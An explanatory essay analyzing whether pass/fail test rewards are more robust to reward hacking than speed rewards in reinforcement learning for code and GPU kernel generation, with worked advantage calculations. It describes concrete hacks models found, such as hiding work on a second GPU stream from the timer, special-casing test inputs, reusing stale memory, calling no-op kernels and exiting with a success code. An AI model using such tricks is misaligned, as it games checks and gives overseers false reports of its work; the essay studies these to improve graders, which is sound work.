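# Whether pass/fail test rewards are really more robust than speed rewards

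## How pass/fail test rewards and speed rewards work

Developers train language models to write code partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Some scores depend only on whether the code passes a set of tests. Others also depend on how fast the code runs, because training on tests alone does little to encourage fast code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on tests alone solved 69.8% of contest problems on a single try, but only 30.7% of its tries were both correct and as fast as the faster half of human solutions.

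Speed rewards have a bad reputation among the engineers who use them. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls one common speed-rewarded task "particularly vulnerable to reward hacking", meaning that models learn to collect the reward without doing the work. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, wrote in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that people widely regard the pass/fail signal from tests as the most reliable reward for repairing software, but they also described how models cheat it.

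A speed reward uses a timer, which code can exploit in ways that have no equivalent in a plain pass/fail test. But a speed reward usually includes a pass/fail test too, because fast code that gives wrong answers is useless, and that test is often the part of the reward that fails.

### How training turns a score into behavior

The model first produces several attempts at the same task. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) sampled 16 per task in its simpler training setup. A grader, the program that runs an attempt and computes its reward, scores each one. The training algorithm then compares each score with the others for that task, and the difference is the attempt's advantage. The algorithm uses these advantages to adjust the model, making attempts like the better ones more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely.

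*CUDA-L1* (2025) explains that the usual algorithms use the reward only to weight this adjustment and never include it in the model's input text. They don't account for why an attempt scored well, so if a wrong program and a right one both score 1, training reinforces both equally.

A task with a pass/fail reward may be a short programming problem with hidden test inputs or a bug in a real software project. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build the bug-fixing tasks. They take a project as it stood before a fix, give the model the bug report, and grade its code with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The Qwen Team generates such tasks automatically and keeps a grader only if it rejects the buggy version and accepts the version with the known fix. This check shows that the tests can tell one wrong program from one right program, but not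 that they will correctly grade the thousands of other programs a model submits during training.

Much of the work on speed rewards concerns kernels, small programs that each run one computation on a graphics processor (GPU). The model typically receives a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write a faster one in CUDA or Triton, two languages for programming GPUs. The PyTorch version provides the correct outputs and often the baseline time. Speed rewards can also be used for ordinary programs, as in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses one for rewriting C++ code.

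### What counts as a reward hack

A reward hack is an attempt that earns reward without doing what the task's designer intended, regardless of the model's state of mind. NIST, the US standards agency, took the same approach to measurement in tests of finished models in 2025, focusing on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. The Qwen Team distinguishes a wrong program that passes because the tests are thin from one that passes because the model actively exploited a leak, such as a copy of the answer online. The difference matters little for the training signal, because the wrong attempt earns the reward either way.

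A hack rate is the share of attempts, outputs or tasks in which someone finds a reward hack, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which of the three is the denominator. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts tasks, and calls a task hackable if the tests accept even one patch that behaves differently from the known correct fix. A task can meet this definition even if no model has ever hacked it, so the share of hackable tasks is not comparable to the share of hacked attempts.

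Counting attempts is also difficult. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the model could overwrite the function that tested it. Some attempts overwrote the function and still failed, while others overwrote it even though their solution was correct. The study puts each of these in its own category, separate from successful hacks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) confirm a hack only if the code contains a trick from a list of known ones, passes the ordinary grader, and fails a stricter grader that blocks the trick. This rule produces few false alarms, but it misses every trick that is not on the list.

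### The two formulas

Let C be 1 if the code passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any. The pass/fail reward is then simply

reward = C

and a typical speed reward, the one in *Dr. Kernel*, is

reward = C + C × speedup, where speedup = baseline time ÷ the code's time.

Wrong code receives 0 however fast it runs. Correct code receives 2 if it matches the baseline's speed and 3 if it runs twice as fast.

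Other groups vary the details. Baronio and colleagues give 0.3 for correctness instead of 1. The C++ reward in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* drops the separate correctness reward, so returning the original program unchanged gets exactly 1. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, pass the total through an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, and Liu and colleagues cap the speedup at 3. In all four designs, code that fails the correctness check gets no reward.

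Chambon and colleagues tested what happens without that condition. When they gave partial reward to fast but wrong code, a smaller model's share of correct solutions fell from about 46% to between 36% and 42%. When they rewarded only speed, it fell to zero.

Their best-performing reward was binary but not pass/fail, because it also measured speed. An attempt earned the higher of two values only if it was correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions. This reward therefore depends on a timer as much as any graded one does. The researchers' remark that simple binary rewards can help avoid hidden reward hacking supports using coarse scores, but it isn't evidence against using timers.

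### One sorting task under both graders

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find new sorting routines. As a made-up example of a similar task, suppose a model must write a function that sorts a long list of numbers in ascending order, and the baseline function takes 100 milliseconds.

| Attempt | Time | Passes the tests? | Pass/fail reward | Speed reward |
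|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly, slowly | 200 ms | yes | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sorts correctly, quickly | 50 ms | yes | 1 | 3 |
| Returns the list unchanged | 0.1 ms | no | 0 | 0 |
| Returns the list unchanged, and every test list happens to be in order already | 0.1 ms | yes | 1 | 1,001 |

In the last row, the timer correctly measured the function's run time of a tenth of a millisecond. The fault is in the choice of test lists, and it affects both graders. The pass/fail grader gives the fake the same reward as an honest solution, while the speed grader gives it more than 300 times the reward of the best honest solution. With the speedup capped at 3, the fake gets 4 and the best honest solution gets 3.

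In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for a kernel that computes ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The standard test inputs contained no negative numbers. The model's kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times. Flipping the sign of the test inputs reveals the error.

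### Where a grader can fail

The ReLU kernel exploited the correctness check, the part of the grader that compares the code's results with the expected ones. Wrong code can pass this check because test cases are missing or because the check tolerates small differences. It needs that tolerance because correct GPU programs often disagree in the last few digits. *CUDA-L1* reports code that stored old results and returned them for new inputs, and occasionally they were close enough to pass.

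A grader can also fail to enforce a task rule, a requirement on how the code must produce its result. Suppose the sorting task forbids the language's built-in sort and the attempt calls it anyway. The output is right, so comparing outputs won't catch the violation. In kernel training, the rule requires the model to write a new kernel, and Liu and colleagues describe models that copied the PyTorch version, or wrote a kernel and never called it.

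This problem often appears in kernel work, but *iCoder-27B* (2026) shows that it can occur without a speed reward. The project's first kernel grader rewarded attempts that produced correct numbers and contained a Triton kernel. Some attempts used a Triton wrapper but passed the whole computation back to the reference library.

The timer measures how long the code takes, but its reading can be wrong even when the code's answer is right. For example, a sorting function could return an object that does no sorting until something reads it. The timer stops when the function returns, before the correctness check reads the object and triggers the sorting. *CUDA-L1* describes this trick on GPUs. It also describes generated code that moved its work to a queue the timer wasn't measuring, which is possible because a GPU can process several queues of work at once. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues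 (2026) found agents replacing the timing function itself.

Measured run times can be wrong even when no program is exploiting the timer. Chambon and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which identical code appeared to run 1.91 times faster than itself. Such noise rewards programs for speedups they didn't achieve. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids it by timing programs on a simulated processor, which gives the same program the same time on every machine. Speed rewards also depend on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that one standard PyTorch setting, which the usual baseline leaves off, makes the baseline more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of the problems. A kernel that only switches this setting on therefore looks like a large improvement.

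Finally, a model can exploit the files a grader reads or the process the grader runs in. For example, a sorting attempt could end the test program with the code for "success" before any outputs are compared. Hu and colleagues study this trick, an object that compares equal to anything, and a configuration file that rewrites failures as passes. In bug-fixing tasks, the project's history may contain the fix, and Gui observed models searching for it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, runs submitted code under an account that cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs.

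Of these four places, only the timer is specific to speed rewards. Pass/fail graders often impose a time limit, but finishing well inside it earns nothing extra. The four places also overlap somewhat. For example, replacing the timing function attacks the timer through the surrounding process, and it works only because the grader runs untrusted code alongside its own clock.

### The opening and the motive

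For any hack, it helps to identify the opening, the part of the grader that let it through, and the motive, the reason the hack was worth doing.

They come apart most clearly with numerical precision. A GPU computes faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, at some cost in accuracy. Lin and colleagues found agents that did a 32-bit task in 16 bits and converted the result back at the end. The timer was right about these kernels, which really were faster. The opening was a correctness check loose enough to accept the less accurate answer, and the remedy was to tighten the tolerance. But the motive was speed. Under a pass/fail reward the same loose check would have accepted the same kernel, and the model would have gained nothing by writing it. (Whether it is a hack at all depends on the designer. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision where the result still meets a tight tolerance.)

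Some hacks in a speed-rewarded training run exploit faults in the tests, so counting every hack against the timer overstates the timer's role. But counting only attacks on the timer understates the effect of the speed reward, because a weakness in the correctness check can go unexploited as long as the model gets no reward for finding it. The ReLU kernel is a mixed case. Returning the input is the fastest possible answer, but it is also the easiest to write, so a pass/fail reward could have encouraged it too.

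### Three versions of the claim

"Speed rewards are easier to cheat" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

1. **Speed rewards have more openings.** For a single task this is close to true by construction, since adding a timer to a pass/fail grader keeps every old opening and adds new ones. It does not carry over to different tasks. A kernel grader that compares numbers on random inputs has no project history to search for the fix, and a bug-fixing grader may have one.

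2. **Training under speed rewards produces more hacks.** An opening matters in training only if the model finds it and profits from it. Testing this takes hack rates from actual training runs, with the same denominator and, ideally, the same tasks and the same method of detection.

3. **Hacks of speed rewards are harder to find and repair.** A grader with ten openings that engineers notice and close within a week may be safer than a grader with one that nobody notices. Here the useful evidence is what happened after people changed a grader, and whether the model then went back to honest work or found another way through.

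## Arguments that speed rewards are easier to cheat, and the replies

Most warnings about speed rewards come from people who train models to write GPU kernels. Liu and colleagues call the task particularly vulnerable. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes kernel generation as "prone to reward hacking". Its examples are calling library functions that the task forbids, running work in the background so that the timer misses it, and changing the benchmark's settings. Baronio and colleagues call reward hacking "prevalent" in kernel writing, which they attribute to the open-ended nature of the engineering task.

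These claims are about kernel tasks, and many of the hacks behind them have little to do with speed. Tehrani and colleagues list six kinds of hack they observed in their work on training GPT-5 with a speed reward. All six break the rule that the model must write a kernel that does the work. In one, the code calls the library's version and passes the result through a kernel that only copies it. In another, a kernel adds zeros to the data. None of the six exploits the timer, and all would get full marks from a pass/fail grader that only compared outputs.

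Liu and colleagues also tested AutoTriton, a kernel-writing model that other researchers had trained for correctness alone. They found hacks in about 10% of the code it wrote for the simplest tasks in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel problems. So some of the vulnerability comes from the kernel task itself and remains even without a speed reward.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives a broader warning. It recommends a graded score for rewards that are easy to game only if developers gate or audit the score, because "smoothness can be exploited". Its advice on using a binary reward in the same situation is "maybe".

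### More openings

The simplest argument is that a speed grader can be cheated in more ways. If both graders use the same correctness check, every hack that works against the pass/fail grader also works against the speed grader, and its timer can also be faked.

This is right, but the timer adds less opportunity for cheating than it may seem. Both rewards require a pass, so the same programs receive reward under both, and the timer only lets some of them receive more than they should. For example, the sorting function that sorts only when something reads its output is an odd but working program under a pass/fail reward, and it becomes a hack only when speed is rewarded.

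The argument also relies on the number of ways to cheat and leaves out how often a model's attempts find them. Hiding work from a GPU timer takes some knowledge of how GPUs queue their work, while calling the library function that the task forbids takes almost none. This may be why Tehrani and colleagues list only easy hacks, even though their grader had a timer.

Speed rewards and pass/fail rewards also often don't share the same correctness check, as the argument assumes they do. A kernel grader can generate new inputs and compute the right answers with the reference program. *CUDA-L1* compares outputs on 1,000 random inputs and criticizes earlier work for using only 5. A bug-fixing grader, by contrast, usually has only the tests that came with the repair.

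Designers of speed rewards also have a reason of their own to improve the tests, and their improvements can make the correctness check better too. Chambon and colleagues started from contest problems whose original tests ran for an average of 0.088 seconds, too short to time reliably. They generated 430,215 new correctness tests and 352,740 tests with larger inputs. Their strict definition of a correct solution allows a program to run out of time on the larger inputs but not to give a wrong answer. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the improved tests with a plain pass/fail reward, its share of correct solutions rose from 43.5% to 46.9%.

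Some speed rewards instead loosen the correctness check. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) subtracts 2 points times the share of tests a program fails, and gives a correct program a speed score that can fall as low as −0.5. Leaving out the reward's other terms, a program that passes four tests out of five scores −0.4, while a correct program that runs at half the baseline's speed scores −0.5. With these numbers, a wrong program can outrank a correct one, which a plain pass/fail reward never allows.

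### One hack among eight attempts

The usual way to compute an attempt's advantage within its group, the attempts at the same task, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, calls the de facto standard. It computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards are spread. Baronio and colleagues and *CUDA-L1* both use this formula with speed rewards.

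Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Seven are honest, and one is a hack that passes the tests.

**Suppose all seven honest attempts fail.** Under the pass/fail reward, the hack gets 1 and the others get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the hack's advantage is 0.875 ÷ 0.331 = √7, or about 2.65. If the grader instead rewards speed and the hack fakes an 18-fold speedup, its reward is 19, but the mean and standard deviation are also 19 times larger, so its advantage is still 2.65. No attempt in a group of eight can have an advantage above √7, whatever the rewards are.

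**All seven honest attempts pass.** Under the pass/fail reward, all eight attempts get 1. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open-source training system, points out that every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Under the speed reward, if the honest attempts run at the baseline's speed, they get 2 each and the hack gets 19. The hack's advantage is again 2.65, and each honest attempt's is −0.38, the same as it would have got for failing.

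The table adds a case in between, where three honest attempts pass at the baseline's speed and four fail.

| Honest attempts that pass | Hack's advantage, pass/fail | Hack's advantage, speed | Correct honest attempt, pass/fail | Correct honest attempt, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 2.65 | 2.65 | none | none |
| 3 of 7 | 1.00 | 2.61 | 1.00 | −0.19 |
| 7 of 7 | 0 | 2.65 | 0 | −0.38 |

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula used in the pass/fail column. If k of N attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of √((N − k)/k), so a hack gains less when more of the honest attempts pass. Its gain hardly changes under the speed reward. In the middle row, training with the speed reward makes three correct solutions less likely because a fake one looked faster.

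Pass/fail rewards therefore favor hacks where honest attempts fail, and speed rewards also favor them where honest attempts succeed. This difference should grow as the model improves. *DAPO* reports that the number of tasks on which every attempt passes keeps rising during training, and its system leaves those tasks out of the update. Once the model masters a task, a pass/fail reward no longer favors hacks on it, but a speed reward still can, because a hack can always report a faster time.

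The first row matters a lot in practice, though, because developers train models on tasks that the models often fail. Baronio and colleagues report that when the model in their early runs could not write correct kernels, the hacked ones were probably the only ones with a positive reward, and normalization reinforced them disproportionately. Their reward included speed, but the same mechanism can operate without a speed reward. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyzes the same situation for pass/fail rewards and shows that when only one attempt succeeds, the update depends on that attempt. If that attempt is a hack, the model has no other success to learn from.

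The middle row also understates how much pass/fail rewards favor a hack that always passes over an honest method that passes only sometimes. The hack and each correct honest attempt have an advantage of 1.00, but the four failed attempts get −1.00 each, so the seven honest attempts average −0.14.

Setting a speed threshold can make this worse. Chambon and colleagues found that with binary rewards that required both speed and correctness, every attempt could get the same reward in around 40–50% of groups at the start of training, mostly because all the attempts had failed. A hack that cleared the threshold in such a group would be the only success. The same would apply to training with a pass mark like that of GSO, a software optimization benchmark that requires a solution to come close to an expert's speedup.

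A speed reward can also favor an honest program over a hack. Suppose six of eight attempts fail. Of the other two, one recognizes the test inputs through a long chain of comparisons and runs no faster than the baseline, and the other is honest and runs twice as fast as the baseline. The pass/fail reward gives both an advantage of 1.73. The speed reward still gives the hack a positive advantage, 1.24, but gives the honest program 2.14. The speed reward helps in this way only when the hack is slow, and special-casing is often very fast, as with the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged.

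### Rewards without a ceiling

A speedup has no upper limit, because a program that has fooled the timer can report a time close to zero.

A graded reward may also make a hack easier to develop. If distorting the timer slightly raises the score a little, training can improve the trick step by step, whereas a pass/fail reward gives no credit until a trick works completely. The warning about smoothness in *What Broke & Why* can be read this way. But the argument applies to any partial credit. Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding code for compiling or for running without errors, neither of which needs a timer, and the model concentrated on these intermediate steps, for example by writing kernels that compiled but weren't correct.

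Developers usually limit the payment for speed. Liu and colleagues chose their cap of 3 partly because timing errors occasionally produce huge values and partly because current models rarely achieve more. Mahmud and colleagues use the base-2 logarithm of the speedup, which rises by 1 each time the speed doubles, and keep it between −0.5 and 4. The upper limit corresponds to a speedup of 16 times. The S-shaped curve that Tehrani and colleagues use is a logistic curve:

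reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(1 + speedup − 1.8))

The table shows what correct code would earn from each design. The logarithmic row gives only the speed part of that reward.

| Reward | Honest, 1× | Honest, 2× | Fake, 18× | Fake, 374× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + speedup, no limit | 2 | 3 | 19 | 375 |
| 1 + speedup, capped at 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Logarithm with limits | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Logistic curve | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

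Without a limit on the reward, a fake 18× speedup raises it above its baseline level by 17 times as much as an honest 2× speedup does. The ratio is about four with the logarithm and about two with the cap or the logistic curve.

Capping the speedup, taking its logarithm or passing it through a logistic curve doesn't change the hack's advantage when all the other attempts earn the same reward and the trainer divides by the standard deviation. If seven honest attempts run at the baseline's speed and the hack's reported speedup is 18×, capping the speedup at 3 changes the rewards from seven 2s and a 19 to seven 2s and a 4. The hack's advantage is 2.65 with all three methods, the same as with no adjustment, because the division rescales whatever gap remains.

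*CUDA-L1* limits a normalized reward instead of the raw speedup. It subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation, and clips the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. The paper justifies the 1.5 limit by saying that a 1.5× speedup is already significant, but the limit is measured in standard deviations, not speedup. The method then normalizes the rewards within each group again. If seven of eight attempts tie, this second normalization puts the outlier back at 2.65. Clipping after it would have kept the outlier at 1.5.

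A cap does help when an honest attempt has made some progress. Suppose six honest attempts run at the baseline's speed, one runs twice as fast, and a hack records an 18× speedup. Without a cap, the hack raises the mean so much that the faster honest attempt gets an advantage of −0.22, and training discourages it. With the speedup capped at 3, its advantage rises to 0.90. The cap mainly protects honest progress in this example, since the hack's own advantage falls only from 2.64 to 2.33.

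If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the cap limits the hack directly. Liu and colleagues only subtract the average reward of the other attempts. In the group where seven honest attempts run at the baseline's speed, the hack's advantage is then 19 − 2 = 17 without a cap and 4 − 2 = 2 with one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the average of the others is the same as subtracting the group mean, apart from a constant factor. Of these steps, only dividing by the standard deviation changes what training optimizes.

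*RLPF* (2026) argues that raw speed rewards work on specialized, comparable tasks but become unstable for general code, because some programs have much more room for improvement than others. Without dividing by each group's standard deviation, a task with possible speedups of 20 times would produce much larger updates than one where 1.2 times is excellent. The division may matter less for larger models. Ge found that dividing within each group gave better results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but at 7 billion the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

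Caps also have a drawback, since some very large speedups are real. In one KernelBench task, the reference program multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. *CUDA-L1* produced a version that runs 64 times as fast because it multiplies each row by a single number and skips all the multiplications by zero. A reward capped at 3 is the same for this version as for one that runs three times as fast.

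### Timing noise

Normalization can turn timing noise into a strong training signal. Suppose eight correct kernels are equally fast, but the timer reads 1.00× for seven of them and 1.05× for the eighth. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as the hack that reported 18×. A pass/fail reward would have given all eight an advantage of zero. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of how AI agent training breaks down, proves a general version of this result. It shows that, with the division, the minimum error that noise causes in the update grows as the variance of the group's rewards shrinks. Chambon and colleagues leave out the division partly for this reason.

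Timing noise can be large. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged code on machines that were also running training, its rank against human solutions changed by an average of 41.2 percentage points. They then moved the timing to a separate cluster. Tehrani and colleagues drop any task whose baseline runs in less than a millisecond, because noise and startup time would dominate the measurement. *CUDA-L1* reserves a whole GPU for each evaluation, runs the reference and the new program in random order for 30 minutes, and discards the result if the measurements vary too much.

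But random timing errors favor one attempt in this group and another in the next, so they largely cancel out over many groups. They slow learning without steering it toward a particular trick, whereas a working hack earns its reward every time. Noise becomes exploitable only if a program can influence it, for example by running erratically and sometimes getting a lucky reading. Mahmud and colleagues guard against this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the variation in a program's run times.

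### Suspicious speeds

A speed reward can also make a hack easier to notice. With a pass/fail reward, the training log shows a 1 for both a hacked pass and a legitimate one, so telling them apart means reading the code or running better tests. A reported speedup of 374 times is itself a reason to inspect the code, and for some kernels engineers can calculate the shortest time the hardware allows and check whether the reported time is possible.

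Cheng and colleagues' grader treats abnormally large speedups as failures. The argument that every pass/fail hack also works under a speed reward doesn't hold when the grader has such a rule. A wrong program that passes the tests in almost no time gets 1 from a pass/fail grader but −1 from theirs, the same score as a program that doesn't compile.

*CUDA-L1* reruns a program on a second GPU if its speedup is above 3× or more than twice the previous best, and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This catches random glitches, but a program that distorts the timing the same way on both GPUs will pass. The project's 18× artefact came from such a trick, which hid work from the timer. To catch deliberate tricks, *CUDA-L1* also uses a second model to examine the code when the reward jumps sharply, comparing it with the three most similar cases from a database of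 known hacks.

An alarm based on speed will flag honest discoveries like the 64× matrix program, so someone has to check what it flags. It will also miss slow hacks. A program that copies the reference solution runs at about 1×, and most of the six hacks that Tehrani and colleagues describe leave the main computation to the library, so their speed should look ordinary. These hacks are as hard to detect under a speed reward as under a pass/fail one.

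Rejecting suspiciously large speedups can also change what the model learns. If the grader rejects a reported 50-fold speedup but accepts a fake 1.5-fold one, training will reinforce the more believable fake.

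## Training runs that rewarded speed

We can work out by argument that a hack would raise a model's reward, but not how often a model will find it. Several teams that trained models with a speed reward have described the hacks they found, and a few counted them. The table below covers five of these runs, four mentioned earlier and one from *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

All five runs concern GPU kernels, and the teams all tested their models on KernelBench. Its Level 1 tasks are single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Its Level 2 tasks are short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can fuse (carry out together).

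| Run | Model | Training tasks | Reward for correct code | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CUDA-L1* | DeepSeek-V3 | KernelBench | speedup | 82 of 250 programs used one timer trick |
| Baronio and colleagues | QwQ-32B, after early runs with smaller models | 180 KernelBench tasks | 0.3 + speedup | no number, but "frequent" in a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters | a public set of kernel tasks | 1 + speedup, with the speedup capped at 3 | about 20% of Level 2 outputs at the start, about 3% at the end |
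| Tehrani and colleagues | GPT-5 | up to 1,000 PyTorch programs | S-shaped curve | no number |
| Woo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | about 11,000 PyTorch programs | speedup up to 2 for the model's plan, 1 for its code | no direct rate, but scores with and without a check for hacks |

### Fooling the timer

The exploit that *CUDA-L1* counted moves work to a second stream, the name for one of a GPU's queues of work. KernelBench's timer watched only the main stream, and the exploit worked like this:

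1. The grader places a start marker in the main stream.
2. The grader calls the generated code. An honest program would put its computation in the main stream, but this one creates a second stream and puts the computation there.
3. The grader places an end marker in the main stream. The GPU reaches it almost immediately, because there is no work between the two markers.
4. The grader waits for the GPU to finish everything, including the second stream. The GPU has already recorded both times, so this wait doesn't count.
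5. The correctness check reads the output, which is complete and correct.

The project found this trick in 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%), and the trick produced a false overall speedup of 18×. If that figure is an average, and the other 168 programs ran about three times as fast as the baseline, the measured speedup of the 82 programs that used the trick must have averaged nearly 50×. With a timer that waits for every stream to finish, the final system's average speedup was 3.12× and its median was 1.42×.

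Only a speed reward encourages this hack, because the output is correct with or without the second stream.

However, the 32.8% figure applies to a model trained against a timer with this particular flaw, and the training method may have made the trick more common. *CUDA-L1* keeps a database of successful programs and their scores. For each new attempt, it puts two of these programs in the prompt, favoring high scorers, and asks the model to work out why the better one is faster. A program with a fake 50× speedup would have earned a large reward and also become a likely example for later attempts to imitate. Ordinary GRPO training would also reward the fake speedup, but it doesn't put earlier programs in later prompts.

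The same model also learned to write code that delays its work, like the sorting function that sorts only when something reads its output. For a matrix multiplication, the generated code returned an object that held both input matrices and an empty result. GitHub users found this trick, and the project gives no count for it, so the 82 programs may not include every timer hack.

### Skipping part of the work

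Other programs were fast because they did less than the task required. The timer measured them correctly, and the fault was in another part of the grader.

KernelBench fixes the size of each problem, such as how many inputs a program must process at once. Some programs in *CUDA-L1* reduced that size and so had less to compute. A smaller problem normally gives a smaller output, which should fail the comparison with the reference. *CUDA-L1* doesn't explain how these programs passed.

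Other programs stored each result under the memory address of its input. Programs reuse memory, so a new input could have the same address as an old one. The code then returned the old answer, which was occasionally close enough to pass. The training prompt forbids changing the problem size and reusing results. For the stream exploit, though, the project concluded that prompt instructions were not enough and that the timer had to change.

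Baronio and colleagues found another flaw in KernelBench's correctness check, which ran the reference program immediately before the generated kernel. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of AI agents that write kernels, explains that a kernel can request memory for its output without clearing it, and the GPU may assign it the block that still holds the reference program's answer. The kernel then passes even if it fills in only part of the output, and it might even pass without writing anything. Baronio and colleagues now run the generated kernel first. They don't report how many kernels passed because of the flaw.

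Liu and colleagues show a program that exploits PyTorch's two modes, one for training a network and one for using it. The task was to write a kernel for layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through a network. The generated code inflated its measured speedup by checking which mode was on and skipping the real computation in training mode, which is the default.

A speed reward encourages all of these tricks, but a pass/fail reward would encourage only some of them. Storing old results takes extra code and often produces wrong answers, so it makes sense only if speed is rewarded. A pass/fail reward would also encourage using leftover memory, because a kernel that computes half the answer, or none of it, is easier to write than a complete one.

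### Not writing the kernel

The most common kind of hack in these reports breaks the rule that the model must write its own kernel. In early runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, Baronio and colleagues saw the model do this in three ways:

- It copied the PyTorch reference program.
- It wrote a broken kernel and added an instruction to use PyTorch if the kernel failed. The kernel did fail, and PyTorch supplied the correct answer.
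- It defined an empty program that inherited everything from the reference, which has the same effect as copying it.

They describe this hacking as frequent, and the small model failed to learn the task. They then switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model, and gave zero reward to code that showed signs of any of the three tricks.

None of the three falsifies the timing, but the speed reward still makes them more attractive. A copy of the reference runs at the baseline's speed and earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. A genuine, correct kernel that runs half as fast earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Under a pass/fail reward, both would earn 1.

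Honest kernels were often slower than PyTorch. Before training, QwQ-32B could produce a correct kernel for 56 of the 100 test tasks, given 16 series of eight tries at each. For 23 of those 56, it produced one at least as fast as PyTorch. For the other 33, a copy of the reference would have earned more reward than the model's best honest kernel.

Tehrani and colleagues found better-disguised versions of this kind of cheating when they trained GPT-5. The table below lists all six of their hack types and compares three automatic checks that teams have used against them. A text search looks for a kernel definition in the code. A reachability check, which Tehrani and colleagues use, follows references from the program's starting point to see whether any leads to the kernel. A launch record, which Liu and colleagues use, lists the kernels that actually run. The entries in the last three columns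 are inferred from how the checks work, and nobody has measured them.

| Hack | What the code does | Text search | Reachability check | Launch record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the library's operation and has no kernel | catches it | catches it | catches it |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | misses it | catches it | catches it |
| Ghost optimization | Calls the kernel only under a condition that is never met | misses it | misses it | catches it |
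| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| Identity kernel | Passes the library's result through a kernel that copies it | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| No-op kernel | Runs a kernel that adds zeros or multiplies by ones | misses it | misses it | misses it |

Tehrani and colleagues have a second copy of GPT-5 read the code to catch hacks that the reachability check misses. It looks for known types of hacks and can flag new ones. They don't report how often it found any of them.

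Timer hacks may be missing from the list partly because the incentive to use them was weak. Tehrani and colleagues note that they did not tune their reward strongly for speed. Training raised the share of test problems that GPT-5 solved on one attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share on which it beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%.

### Is partial work a hack?

The teams disagree about programs that do some of the work in a new kernel and leave the rest to the library. On Level 2 tasks, QwQ-32B often wrote a kernel for a simple step, such as ReLU, and left the compute-heavy step, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues treat such programs as reward hacking and give them zero reward.

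Liu and colleagues call similar behavior "lazy optimization" and don't count it as hacking, because a new kernel does run and the answer is correct. In one of their examples, the generated kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the program's GPU time.

Woo and colleagues have the strictest rule. They use another language model as a judge and tell it to reject code that leaves any part of the core computation to the library. Yet they ask the model being trained only to replace "as many PyTorch operators as possible". In one example from their training run, that model wrote a real kernel for two steps of a small network and used the library for a matrix multiplication. The program counts as invalid, although it arguably follows the prompt.

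Hack rates for Level 2 tasks therefore depend heavily on this choice, because the same program can count as a hack in one study, lazy in another and acceptable in a third.

### How much of the cheating came from the speed reward

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how hacks affect training. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice with the same speed reward, but the grader rejected programs that never ran a new kernel in only one of the runs. They then evaluated both models with this check on, measuring how often their Level 2 programs were both correct and at least as fast as PyTorch.

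Without the check, this share stopped improving after about 50 training steps, whereas the model trained with it kept improving. A final version of the 8-billion-parameter model, which included several other changes, reached 46.0%, up from 8.8% before reinforcement learning.

The experiment shows that unchecked hacks can stop real progress. It doesn't show that the speed part of the reward caused the hacks, because a program that never runs its kernel can also pass a plain test of its output. Testing whether the speed part was the cause would require repeating both runs with a pass/fail reward.

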